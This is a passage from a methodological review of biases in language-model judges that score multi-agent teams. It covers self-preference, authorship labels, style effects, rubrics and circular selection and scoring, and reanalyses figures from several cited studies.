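Removing role names takes less work. The evaluator replaces "senior reliability engineer" with "agent 3" throughout the transcript, including where other agents use the name. The evidence that this helps is only indirect. Brown and colleagues tested different sources for the misleading note and found that a domain expert had the most influence and another language-model judge the least, but confident claims had a substantial effect whatever their source. Neutral names may therefore weaken the cue but leave claims such as "I have verified the findings" persuasive. The evaluator should still tell the judge which agent was supposed to check the work if the verdict depends on whether it did.

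Scoring criteria separately has the most direct support. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent prompts. On accuracy, answers with grammar mistakes scored 1018 and those with major factual errors scored 794, the reverse of their order in the overall ratings. Style still had some influence, because correct answers without language mistakes scored 1200. Feuer and colleagues collected five ratings alongside an overall verdict, and these were much less distinct. This may be because the judge gave them all at once, but the studies differ in other ways too. The evaluator also has to combine the separate scores. For the crash, it would make sense to compare the teams on diagnosis and evidence first and use clarity only to break a tie.

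The simplest control is to tell the judge to ignore style, but it isn't reliable. Zhou and colleagues instructed every judge to disregard the language of the answers, and most still favoured English. They had no comparison prompt without this instruction, so it's unclear whether the instruction reduced the preference.

A more specific warning worked better against the false expert review. Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this warning, the review overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong ones, down from 30%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of review the judge would see. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement of the task only reduced the share of correct verdicts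 overturned from 18% to 16%. In a team discussion, a broad warning might likewise make the judge dismiss a reviewer who had actually checked the disk.

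## Self-preference and what counts as the judge's own work

Suppose GPT-5.5 judges two unsigned diagnoses of the nightly crash, one by a team of GPT-5.5 agents and one by a team of Claude agents, and picks the GPT-5.5 team's. This verdict has at least four possible explanations, and "self-preference" can refer to any of them.

| Explanation | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The judge correctly saw that its own model did better work | Use gold labels to find the pairs its own model should win, and check that the judge picks it |
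| The judge favours its own model's work even when it is worse | Take pairs its own model should lose, replace that model's text with an equally poor one by another model, and see whether the judge's support falls |
| The judge favours familiar wording, whoever wrote it | Compare its own text with other models' text that it finds equally familiar |
| The judge favours text with a label saying it is the judge's own | Keep the text the same and change only the label |

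Only the first explanation describes good judgement. The others are biases, and they need different remedies. For example, removing a label doesn't stop a judge from preferring familiar wording. The biases can also occur together. A model usually finds its own text familiar, so a judge that prefers familiar wording will mostly favour its own text, even if it doesn't know who wrote what.

### Early evidence

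Zheng and colleagues' 2023 comparison of win rates was inconclusive. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Recognition might cause the preference, but both could come from something else, such as familiar wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that the 2024 study had no human evaluators for comparison, so some of the preference might have been deserved.

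Wataoka and colleagues used conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight models judged pairs of answers that included one of their own, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

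However, an unbiased judge can also get a high score on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer with the same 88% probability on every pair, and whose errors were unrelated to the voters' errors, would agree with people on 88% of the pairs they gave to GPT-4 and 12% of those they gave to its rival, for a score of 0.76. By a simpler comparison, using the counts behind its score, GPT-4 chose its own answer only 2.3 percentage points more often than people did (2,012 of 2,238 pairs, or 89.9%, against 1,960, or 87.6%).

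The same study tested whether familiarity explains self-preference, using perplexity to measure how familiar each answer was to six open models. Four of the models favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that they were responding to familiarity rather than authorship.

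The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the judge with the highest score. One of their examples suggests another explanation. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by saying that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred the answer with the disclaimer, perhaps because it was applying the same policy that had led it to write the disclaimer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) later found, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity.

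### Subtracting the win rate the judge deserves

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that gold labels give them. The gold labels are the majority vote of three other language models. On a sample of 100 pairs, this panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The panel and the annotators gave similar win rates, 66% and 63%, so the labels are more reliable for overall win rates than for individual pairs.

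Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct put its own win rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 52.3%, while Llama put it at 50.0%. The gold figure was 54.5%, so Qwen had rated itself slightly too low. Without the subtraction, the gap between the two judges would look like self-preference.

Judges can lean toward or against their own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions, the deviations ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. These percentages refer to Elo ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point, so their direction is more informative than their size. The other judges' average isn't necessarily correct either, since GPT-4o may have rated its own answers accurately while the others were too generous.

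UDA trains a small neural network to adjust the rating updates so that the judges' ratings move closer together. On the researchers' own data set, the deviations ranged from −21% to +56% before the adjustment and from −15% to +4% after it, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But if most of the judges share a bias, bringing their ratings closer together will preserve it.

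*Beyond the Surface* also concludes that larger models show less self-preference. Its bias score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 points for the 14B version. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can get a high score without favouring itself. If its own answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time, which gives a bias score of 42 points.

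### How much of the effect is uncertainty

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Earlier studies had looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse and counted every vote for it as self-preference. But the judge's model had got these questions wrong, so it may have been unable to recognise the correct solution and could have chosen its own answer by guessing.

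Roytburg and colleagues therefore keep the question and the better answer the same but replace the judge's own answer with one by another model that also lost to the better answer:

**excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer**

If several other models gave a worse answer, the researchers average over those models, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is greater than zero.

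When Llama-3.1-70B judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions it had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 46.8% chance of being chosen over a correct one. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance of about 39.5%, so its excess self-preference was 7.3 points. Most of its apparent self-preference was a general failure to recognise the right answer.

The researchers applied this test to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The AlpacaEval results, which reuse the answers and labels from *Beyond the Surface*, show how much the correction can change the picture:

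| Judge | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, regardless of who had written the worse answer. The larger judges in this family chose their own worse answers less often, but more of those choices were due to self-preference.

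The 89.6% figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 experiments, excluding four on news summaries. In some of the 50, the judge chose its own worse answers less often than other models' worse answers, so the reduction exceeded 100% and raised the average. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the conclusion holds. In the four excluded experiments, which reproduce the design by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries.

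Some judges still showed a large bias. The excess was 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, and 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B on the exam questions. The last two figures come from only 58 and 50 questions, but both are statistically significant.

The replacement answers may not be equally bad. Each lost to the same better answer, but one could be nearly right and another nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and found similar results with more statistical error. The judges' overall win rates were also close to those of the models supplying the replacements.

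The baseline can also absorb real biases. If the judge favours familiar wording and the replacement sounds familiar too, the subtraction removes part of that preference. The same happens with a preference for related models' text if the replacement comes from a related model. The test measures how much the judge favours its own text over the replacements, so the part it removes isn't necessarily all uncertainty.

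A judge's uncertainty can also distort a comparison between teams, even without favouritism. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 problems. Both solve 60, only A solves another 20, and only B solves the other 20. The judge is the same model as A, so it can solve the 20 problems that only A solves, and it picks A on 19 of them. It can't solve the 20 that only B solves, so it chooses at random and picks each model 10 times. A therefore wins 29 of these 40 comparisons, or 72.5%, although the models are equally good and the judge ignores authorship.

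The replacement test would correctly show no self-preference here, because the judge would guess just as often if another model had written the wrong answer. But an evaluator would still rank A above B, and hiding who wrote each answer wouldn't change that. The evaluator would need a judge that can solve the problems B solved, or answers that can be checked without a judge. If a team includes the judge's model, the team and the judge may share blind spots in the same way.

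### What a label does

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select text instead of writing it, to separate authorship from writing style. Each of ten models chose the 20 requirements it found most useful for a story from a list of 200, each a one-sentence description of something such as a character or an event. Each model did this 30 times. All ten then rated the 300 selections on four seven-point scales without knowing which model had made them.

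Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than the others' on average. GPT-5.5 gave its own 0.86 points more, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. But other judges also liked the selections of some of the models that seemed to prefer their own. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. The effect varied substantially between judges when the analysis allowed it to, so individual judges may still be biased even though the average is near zero.

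In a second experiment, the researchers showed the judges every selection under two labels, one calling it "your own selection" and the other calling it the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and six judges did both.

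Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, which are more like the reports a team would write. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116. In both experiments the judges rated one text at a time, and the effect might be larger or smaller when they compare two texts with different labels.

### Two judges and the same agents' work

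The evidence so far comes mostly from answers and short proposals. *AgentLens* compares the trajectories of two coding agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Sonnet 4.6, and uses each model as a judge. The judges compared the same trajectories on five aspects, including the end result, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with. This gave 157 comparisons.

The judges picked different winners in 23% of them. In 18%, each picked the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each picked the other agent. To turn these figures into win rates, let *a* be the share of comparisons in which both judges picked the GPT-5.5 agent. If no other disagreements involve ties, then:

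- With GPT-5.5 as judge, the GPT-5.5 agent wins *a* + 18%.
- With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, it wins *a* + 5%.

Changing the judge therefore changes the win rate by 13 percentage points, whatever the value of *a*. (The exact counts, 29 and 7 of 157, give 14 points.) The gap combines both judges' preferences, so it isn't possible to tell from it how much each contributes. If the two win rates were 65% and 52%, for example, the difference would be 0.54 in log-odds. GPT-5.5's preference might account for all of that, Sonnet 4.6's might, or each might account for half.

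Different style preferences could produce the same gap. Suppose GPT-5.5 rates brief progress reports higher, Sonnet 4.6 rates detailed ones higher, and each writes the kind it rates higher. Each judge would then tend to pick its own family's agent, but it would be just as likely to pick any other agent that wrote the same way. The breakdown by aspect fits this explanation. Pleasantness, the most subjective of the five aspects, accounts for 11 of the 29 cases in which each judge favoured its own family and none of the 7 opposite cases. The other four aspects split 18 to 7, so pleasantness doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

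Adding agents from unrelated families, some brief and some detailed, would help separate a taste for a particular style from self-preference. If GPT-5.5 favoured its own agent over equally brief agents of similar quality, a taste for brevity would not be enough to explain it. The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each pair of trajectories gets five verdicts, and a judge that favours an agent's style may prefer that agent on several aspects at once.

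*AgentLens* checked for order effects with two other pairs: two runs of GLM-5.1, and Opus 4.7 against Haiku 4.5. When the researchers swapped the agents' order, the part of the average score that depended on order was at most 0.04, while Opus's advantage over Haiku was between 0.37 and 0.51. Large order effects in individual comparisons could still cancel out in these averages. Because the check used different agents, it doesn't rule out an order effect in the self-preference test. If the GPT-5.5 agent always came first, and GPT-5.5 favoured the first slot more than Sonnet 4.6 did, the difference would look like self-preference.

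The judges also relied mainly on written reviews of each trajectory and consulted the trajectories to confirm details. The model that writes such reviews could affect the verdict even if the final judge is neutral.

A judge might also favour its own model family by overlooking that family's mistakes. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a data set that can help test this. Two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, flagged errors in the individual steps of customer-service and data-science agents, which ran on either the smaller GPT-OSS-20B or the same Qwen3-235B. Human annotators then decided whether each flagged step contained an error and whether the judge had explained it correctly. The data set therefore includes models' criticism of their own work, of work by another model in their family, and of work by a model from a different family.

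The number of flags would be a poor measure of leniency, because one agent may make fewer mistakes. A fairer test would count the confirmed errors in the Qwen agent's trajectories that only the GPT judge flagged, and those that only the Qwen judge flagged. Even this would leave out errors that both judges missed, since the annotators reviewed only what a judge had flagged. *Counsel* therefore provides better evidence of whether a judge's criticisms are right than of whether the judge criticises its own family too little. A full test of leniency would need trajectories with known errors, in which both families' agents make the same mistakes.

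### When the judge's model wrote part of the transcript

With a mixed team, it isn't obvious what counts as the judge's own work. The simplest choice for the "own share" in the log-odds model is the fraction of the words in a team's transcript that the judge's model wrote. If it wrote a quarter of team X's transcript and none of team Y's, X gains a quarter of *s*, the strength of self-preference.

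Other definitions can give very different results. Suppose the judge's model is one of three agents in team X. It writes 300 of the transcript's 3,000 words, but it also writes the whole of the final report. Team Y is equally good and doesn't use the judge's model. With *s* = 0.8:

| How to measure the own share | Own share of X | X's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the transcript | 10% | 52% |
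| Agents in the team | 33% | 57% |
| Words in the final report | 100% | 69% |

This proportional model is untested, and its assumption that every word counts equally may be wrong. If the bias comes from recognising an author, one distinctive message might have nearly the full effect. If it comes from familiar wording, the judge might also favour messages from other agents that have copied its model's phrases. A model can also shape a team's work without writing any of it, for example by choosing which draft to submit.

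An experiment could take a three-agent transcript with fixed content and have the judge's model phrase none, one, two or all of the agents' parts. An unrelated model would phrase the rest at the same length, and annotators would check that the meaning hadn't changed. If the parts are equally long and self-preference is proportional to the share of text the judge's model wrote, the log-odds of the judge choosing that team should rise in equal steps. A jump after the first part would suggest that the judge recognizes its own writing. The experiment should also vary which model writes the final report, because a judge may give it more weight than the discussion.

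### Which controls help

Evaluators often choose a judge from a family that neither team uses, as Auto-Arena does. This removes direct self-preference, but the judge may still prefer the same style as one team or miss the same errors. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, even across families, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' outputs. Excluding the teams' families also leaves few capable judges if the teams use models from several major developers.

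The evidence for family preference is weaker than for self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrate other Gemma models, especially the small Gemma-4B. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the two larger Gemma judges gave Gemma-4B 3.1 and 4.4 points more than a reference panel did. But two Llama judges and two of the three Qwen judges gave it 3.2 to 4.9 points more, so many judges may overrate the small model regardless of family. Excluding related judges is still a sensible precaution when a good alternative is available.

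**Hiding authorship** should come before any other control, because Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels and a judge rarely needs to know which model wrote a text. As with role names, the evaluator has to remove model names throughout a team's transcript. The work may still be identifiable without them. Even when the models in that study only selected sentences, a simple classifier identified the source 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the judges showed no self-preference on average in the unlabelled test, so an identifiable pattern doesn't always lead to bias.

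Authorship obfuscation goes further by changing words or paraphrasing sentences to disguise the writer. Mahbub and Feng tested it on answers to reading-comprehension questions. Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same design and found excess self-preference of 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout, but negative values for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. If a judge has no excess self-preference, obfuscation can't reduce it, so any improvement must have another cause.

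*Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when both answers had an "attractive" style, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when both were humorous. The remaining bias might come from the content or from traces of the original wording.

Chen and colleagues checked the rewriting by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after, which largely overlapped. This is weak evidence that the details survived, because removing the word "not" can reverse a diagnosis while barely changing its representation. Both teams' texts should go through the same rewriter, preferably one unrelated to the judge, because a related rewriter could make the two texts more familiar to the judge by different amounts.

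Activation steering changes the judge instead of the text. A researcher looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies self-preference, then adds or subtracts it while the model judges. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. It also requires good examples, because a judge's votes for its own wrong answers often reflect uncertainty, and a pattern learned from them might make the judge more confident without making it fairer. Roytburg and colleagues recommend choosing the examples with a controlled measurement. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is easier, but they found that this had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

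Rubrics replace the overall comparison with a list of yes-or-no questions about each text. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on questions whose answers software could check: whether a text followed instructions such as "use no commas", and whether a program would pass particular tests. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own model's failures by its rate for unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

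On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically significant. On the programs, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's high ratio may matter less in practice, because 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of others' would have a ratio of 20.

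To check whether GPT-5's own failures were just harder to spot, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was 0 in the easiest. This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but GPT-5 could still have a blind spot. If it misunderstood a problem when writing the program, it could misunderstand the problem again when judging, even if the other judges found it easy.

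On the instructions, self-preference was significantly weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can more easily identify and favour its own text when it sees both together. For the crash, the evaluator could use a rubric to check whether each team's report names the backup job as the cause and whether its record includes a check of the disk. The evaluator would score each team separately and then compare the totals.

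Self-preference also depends on how the questions are worded. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than the reference panel did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Self-preference was stronger for questions about communication than for questions about accuracy, and stronger when a "yes" counted against the text. So "The report explains the cause clearly" is a riskier criterion than "The report gives the time at which the disk filled up".

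## Selecting a team's answer and scoring it with the same judge

Judges also work inside teams. Suppose three agents each write a diagnosis of the nightly crash, a judge picks one, and the team sends it to the engineer. The engineer then asks the same judge whether the team's diagnosis is better than a single agent's. The judge has already preferred this text to two others, so whatever led to that choice, whether sound evidence or a neat table, will probably affect the score too.

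### Selector quality and the threshold

How much a judge can add depends on the candidates. A random pick gives the engineer a diagnosis of average quality, and a perfect pick gives the best of the three. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, define selector quality as the share of this gap that the judge captures:

**selector quality = (quality of the chosen candidate − average quality) ÷ (quality of the best candidate − average quality)**

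All these values are averages over many tasks. A judge that picks at random scores 0, and one that always takes the best candidate scores 1. A judge that tends to pick candidates of below-average quality has a negative score. Rearranging the definition gives the quality of the answer the team submits:

**quality of the team's answer = average + selector quality × (best − average)**

Suppose a diverse team uses three different models. Its candidates average 6 out of 10, and the best of each three averages 9. A uniform team uses three copies of one strong model, whose answers average 7.5. The diverse team's answer is worth 6 + 3 × selector quality, which exceeds 7.5 only when selector quality is above 0.5. With a selector quality of 0.8, the diverse team scores 8.4 and wins. With 0.3, it scores 6.9 and loses. In general:

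**threshold = (uniform team's quality − diverse team's average) ÷ (diverse team's best − diverse team's average)**

The calculation assumes that copies of one model write such similar answers that choosing among them does not raise the score. If the best of the three copies' answers averaged 8 instead of 7.5, a good judge would also help the uniform team, and the threshold would rise to 0.6.

Maryanskyy and colleagues use the threshold to explain a disagreement in earlier research. The 2024 system Mixture-of-Agents did better with a mix of models, while a 2025 study found that copies of one strong model outperformed a mix. In both, a model blended the candidates into a new answer instead of picking one. Blending can't capture the advantage of an outstanding candidate, so on this account its selector quality is about 0 or lower, and a diverse team gains little from it. The 2024 system may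 have done better because it refined its answers over several rounds. The researchers call this a hypothesis, since their experiment repeats neither study.

### Five designs on 42 tasks

The experiment covers six tasks in each of seven categories: coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. Every team has three agents. In three designs, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2 compare the candidate answers in pairs, in random order, and choose one. In the fourth, the agents themselves vote for the best answer. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet blends the candidate answers into one.

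The same three judges then compared each team's answer with one that Claude Opus wrote in a single call. A tie counted as half a win, and a Bradley–Terry model adjusted the results for each judge's leanings. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than one call to Opus. The last column shows the results of a later check by judges that had taken no part in the selection.

| Team | How it produces its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
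|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges choose | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet blends | 0.179 | 0.312 |

With the original judges, the diverse team did much better than the uniform one when judges chose the answer, but had no advantage when the agents voted. Blending did worst. These results fit the threshold model, but the experiment doesn't measure selector quality. Measuring it would require the quality of the best candidate and the average quality of all the candidates, which could be estimated by picking one at random. Maryanskyy and colleagues estimate a threshold of 0.567 from a pilot with eight tasks and describe a win rate of 0.810 as well above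 it, but the threshold is for selector quality, which is on a different scale from a win rate.

Blending may also have lost because Sonnet wrote the blended answers, while Opus, usually the stronger of the two, wrote the baseline. Having Opus do the blending would separate the effect of blending from the difference between the models.

The team with Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, did best and cost 40% as much as the team with GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that a weak candidate makes the best one easier to recognise. They treat the finding as exploratory because they hadn't planned the comparison and because replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku also changed the mix of model families.

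### How circular scoring can create a win

Suppose the three candidates and the baseline are equally good, but the judge consistently prefers some irrelevant feature, such as a table at the end. The judge picks the candidate that best fits this preference and then compares it with the baseline. The team loses only if the baseline fits the preference better than all three candidates, which happens a quarter of the time if the four texts are otherwise alike. The team therefore wins 75% of its comparisons without being any better. If a different judge with unrelated preferences did the scoring, the team would win 50%.

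A judge that ranked texts perfectly by quality would produce the same 75% win rate if the four texts varied in quality. It would pick the best of three candidates, which would beat a fourth text of the same kind three times out of four. The win rate is the same whether the judge rewards quality or its own taste, so telling the two apart requires a separate measure of quality.

Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and offer the uniform team as evidence against serious inflation. Its answers went through the same selection and scoring, yet it won only 51.2% of the time. But the three copies of Opus wrote nearly indistinguishable answers, and the independent judges called a tie in all 756 comparisons for this design. A judge's preference for tables, for example, can't inflate the score if all three candidates have the same table, so the uniform team's result is weak evidence about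 inflation in a team whose answers differ.

In a more informative check, three independent judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5) rescored the answers, and the diverse team's win rate fell from 0.810 to 0.611. GPT-4o-mini called a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons, so the main figures come from the other two judges. The ranking of the five designs stayed the same, except that the uniform team and the voting team traded places.

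The paper states that win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, but the figures show that this range describes the differences between designs:

| Comparison | Difference, original judges | Difference, independent judges | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges choosing against Sonnet blending | 0.631 | 0.299 | 53% |
| Diverse team against uniform team | 0.298 | 0.111 | 63% |
| Judges choosing against agents voting | 0.314 | 0.105 | 67% |

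The diverse team's win rate fell by 25%. Its lead over the baseline, measured from 0.5, fell by 64%, from 0.310 to 0.111.

Circular scoring may not explain all of this, because the new judges also called far more ties. Across all designs, Gemini 2.0 Flash called a tie in 76.7% of comparisons and GLM-5 in 50.3%. Counting ties as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50%. If a judge calls a tie in half of all comparisons and prefers the team in 80% of the rest, the reported win rate is only 65%.

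The blending design shows that differences between the judges can shift a win rate even without selection. No judge selected its answer, yet its win rate moved from 0.321 below parity to 0.188 below, a shrinkage of 41%. If ties and other differences between the judges had a similar effect on the diverse team, they would account for a large part of its 64% shrinkage. A cleaner test would keep the same three judges but have one select the answer and the other two score it, then rotate the roles. This would remove the overlap between selecting and scoring without changing how readily the judges call ties.

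The paper also reports results with all three independent judges, but they are hard to interpret. The uniform team has a win rate of 0.000, although every verdict on it was a tie and a tie should count as half a win. The diverse team has 0.500 in the same column, which would mean no advantage over a single call to Opus. Neither number is good evidence until it is clear how ties were counted in that column.

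### Three judges that disagree

The average win rate conceals large differences between the original judges. These are their unadjusted rates when judges chose the answer:

| Judge | Diverse team with GPT-5.4 | Uniform team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.958 | 0.500 | +0.458 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.756 | 0.518 | +0.238 |
| DeepSeek-V3p2 | 0.595 | 0.619 | −0.024 |

Maryanskyy and colleagues say DeepSeek's verdicts show the same pattern more weakly. This is true for choosing one answer versus blending several, which DeepSeek scored 0.595 and 0.345. But DeepSeek, the only one of the three judges from a model family that supplied no agents, rated the diverse team slightly lower than the uniform one, so its verdicts don't support the paper's main claim about diversity.

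The judges' agreement on the diverse team, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.095. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce, given how often each judge reaches each verdict, and 1 when they always agree. The researchers attribute the low value to judges with different priorities ranking varied candidates differently, but part of it follows from how often each judge preferred the team. Sonnet did so almost every time and DeepSeek only about 60% of the time, so, ignoring ties, their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12. Averaged over the three pairs of judges, the maximum is about 0.33. The actual average is far below that, which suggests that the judges agreed little about which answers were better. They may still have chosen good answers, but their agreement is not evidence that they did.

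Sonnet's 0.958 is unlikely to be due to a preference for its own family, because the baseline also came from a Claude model. When the judges chose the team's Opus answer, the final comparison was between two Claude texts. When they chose the answer by GPT-5.4 or Gemini, a preference for Claude would have helped the baseline. Such a preference could also have made the judges choose Opus's answer more often, but that would have made the team's answer more like the baseline and moved its win rate towards 0.5.

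Family preference could have helped the team when GPT-5-mini was the judge, since GPT-5.4 was on the team and not in the baseline. But under GPT-5-mini the win rate was even higher, at 0.893, for the team with Haiku, which had no GPT agent. Sonnet's figure is more consistent with a stable preference that affected both selection and scoring, or with an ability to recognise better answers.

The experiment never compares GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone with Opus, so the judges may have preferred one of those models to Opus regardless of diversity. The same candidates gave no advantage when the agents voted, which is some evidence against this, but the agents may have voted mostly for Opus's answers.

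### When an answer key does the scoring

Questions with known answers avoid circular scoring, because the judge selects an answer but doesn't decide whether it is right. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, collected many independent answers to each of more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine, reasoning and other subjects. A judge then ranked sets of eight answers, seeing the candidates' reasoning in random order but not the options they had chosen. In the main setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and ranked the answers.

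Ji and colleagues found that the judge was least reliable on the group of questions with the smallest share of correct answers, where it ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one less often than the 50% expected by chance. Its reliability rose steeply as that share increased, reaching half of its eventual gain over chance when 14.7% of the answers were correct.

The same rise appeared when every set had exactly two correct and six wrong candidates, so it can't be explained by the judge seeing more correct ones. Questions that rarely produce a correct answer also tend to produce convincing wrong ones. When the judge and the writer are the same model, they could share the misconceptions behind those wrong answers. That is not the whole explanation, because a different judge, Mimo v2.5, showed the same pattern on DeepSeek's answers.

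The researchers then applied different selection rules to 81,390 stored sets of eight, without generating any new text:

| Selection rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Most frequent answer | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Frequency and judge's ranking combined | 70.82–70.95% |

The combined rule weights each candidate by its rank, adds up the weights for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. In one version, the weights from first to eighth place are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose five agents blame a memory leak for the crash and three blame the backup job. If the judge ranks the three backup reports first, second and fifth, the backup job wins by 129 points (64 + 49 + 16) to 75, although more agents blamed the leak.

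Combining the judge's ranking with how often each answer appears gives a single favourite less influence. If the judge put one backup report first and the other two last, the leak would win by 135 to 69. This can reject a correct answer that only the judge recognised, but it can also reject a wrong answer that reads well. Frequency shows what independent attempts agree on, and the ranking shows which reasoning looks sound, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Applying the same weights to a randomly shuffled ranking would add no information about correctness.

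These results also allow a rough estimate of selector quality, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that a selector captures. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the possible gain is at most 57.5 points. Selector quality is therefore at least 0.37 for frequency, 0.46 for the judge's first choice and 0.49 for the combined rule. The true values are higher because some sets contain no correct answer. The combined rule captures about a third more of the possible gain than frequency alone, whatever the maximum accuracy is.

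A judge that ranks answers worse than chance on the hardest questions can still improve accuracy, because those questions are a small part of the total and the judge ranks answers well on most others. Voting also does poorly when correct answers are scarce. If only one of eight candidates is right, a vote usually fails, while a random pick succeeds one time in eight. The judge's first choice beat voting by 6.02 points when fewer than 12.5% of a question's answers were correct and by 7.87 points when the share was between 12.5% and 62.5%. It was 3.22 points worse than voting when more than 62.5% of the answers, but not all, were correct.

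For the same reason, a judge helps most when there are few candidates. With two candidates, the judge's first choice was 13.5 points more accurate than a vote, but with 14 or 16 there was no clear difference. These comparisons may somewhat understate the value of voting, because the prompts asked the writer to consider a different option each time, which could have produced a wider range of wrong answers than ordinary repeated sampling.

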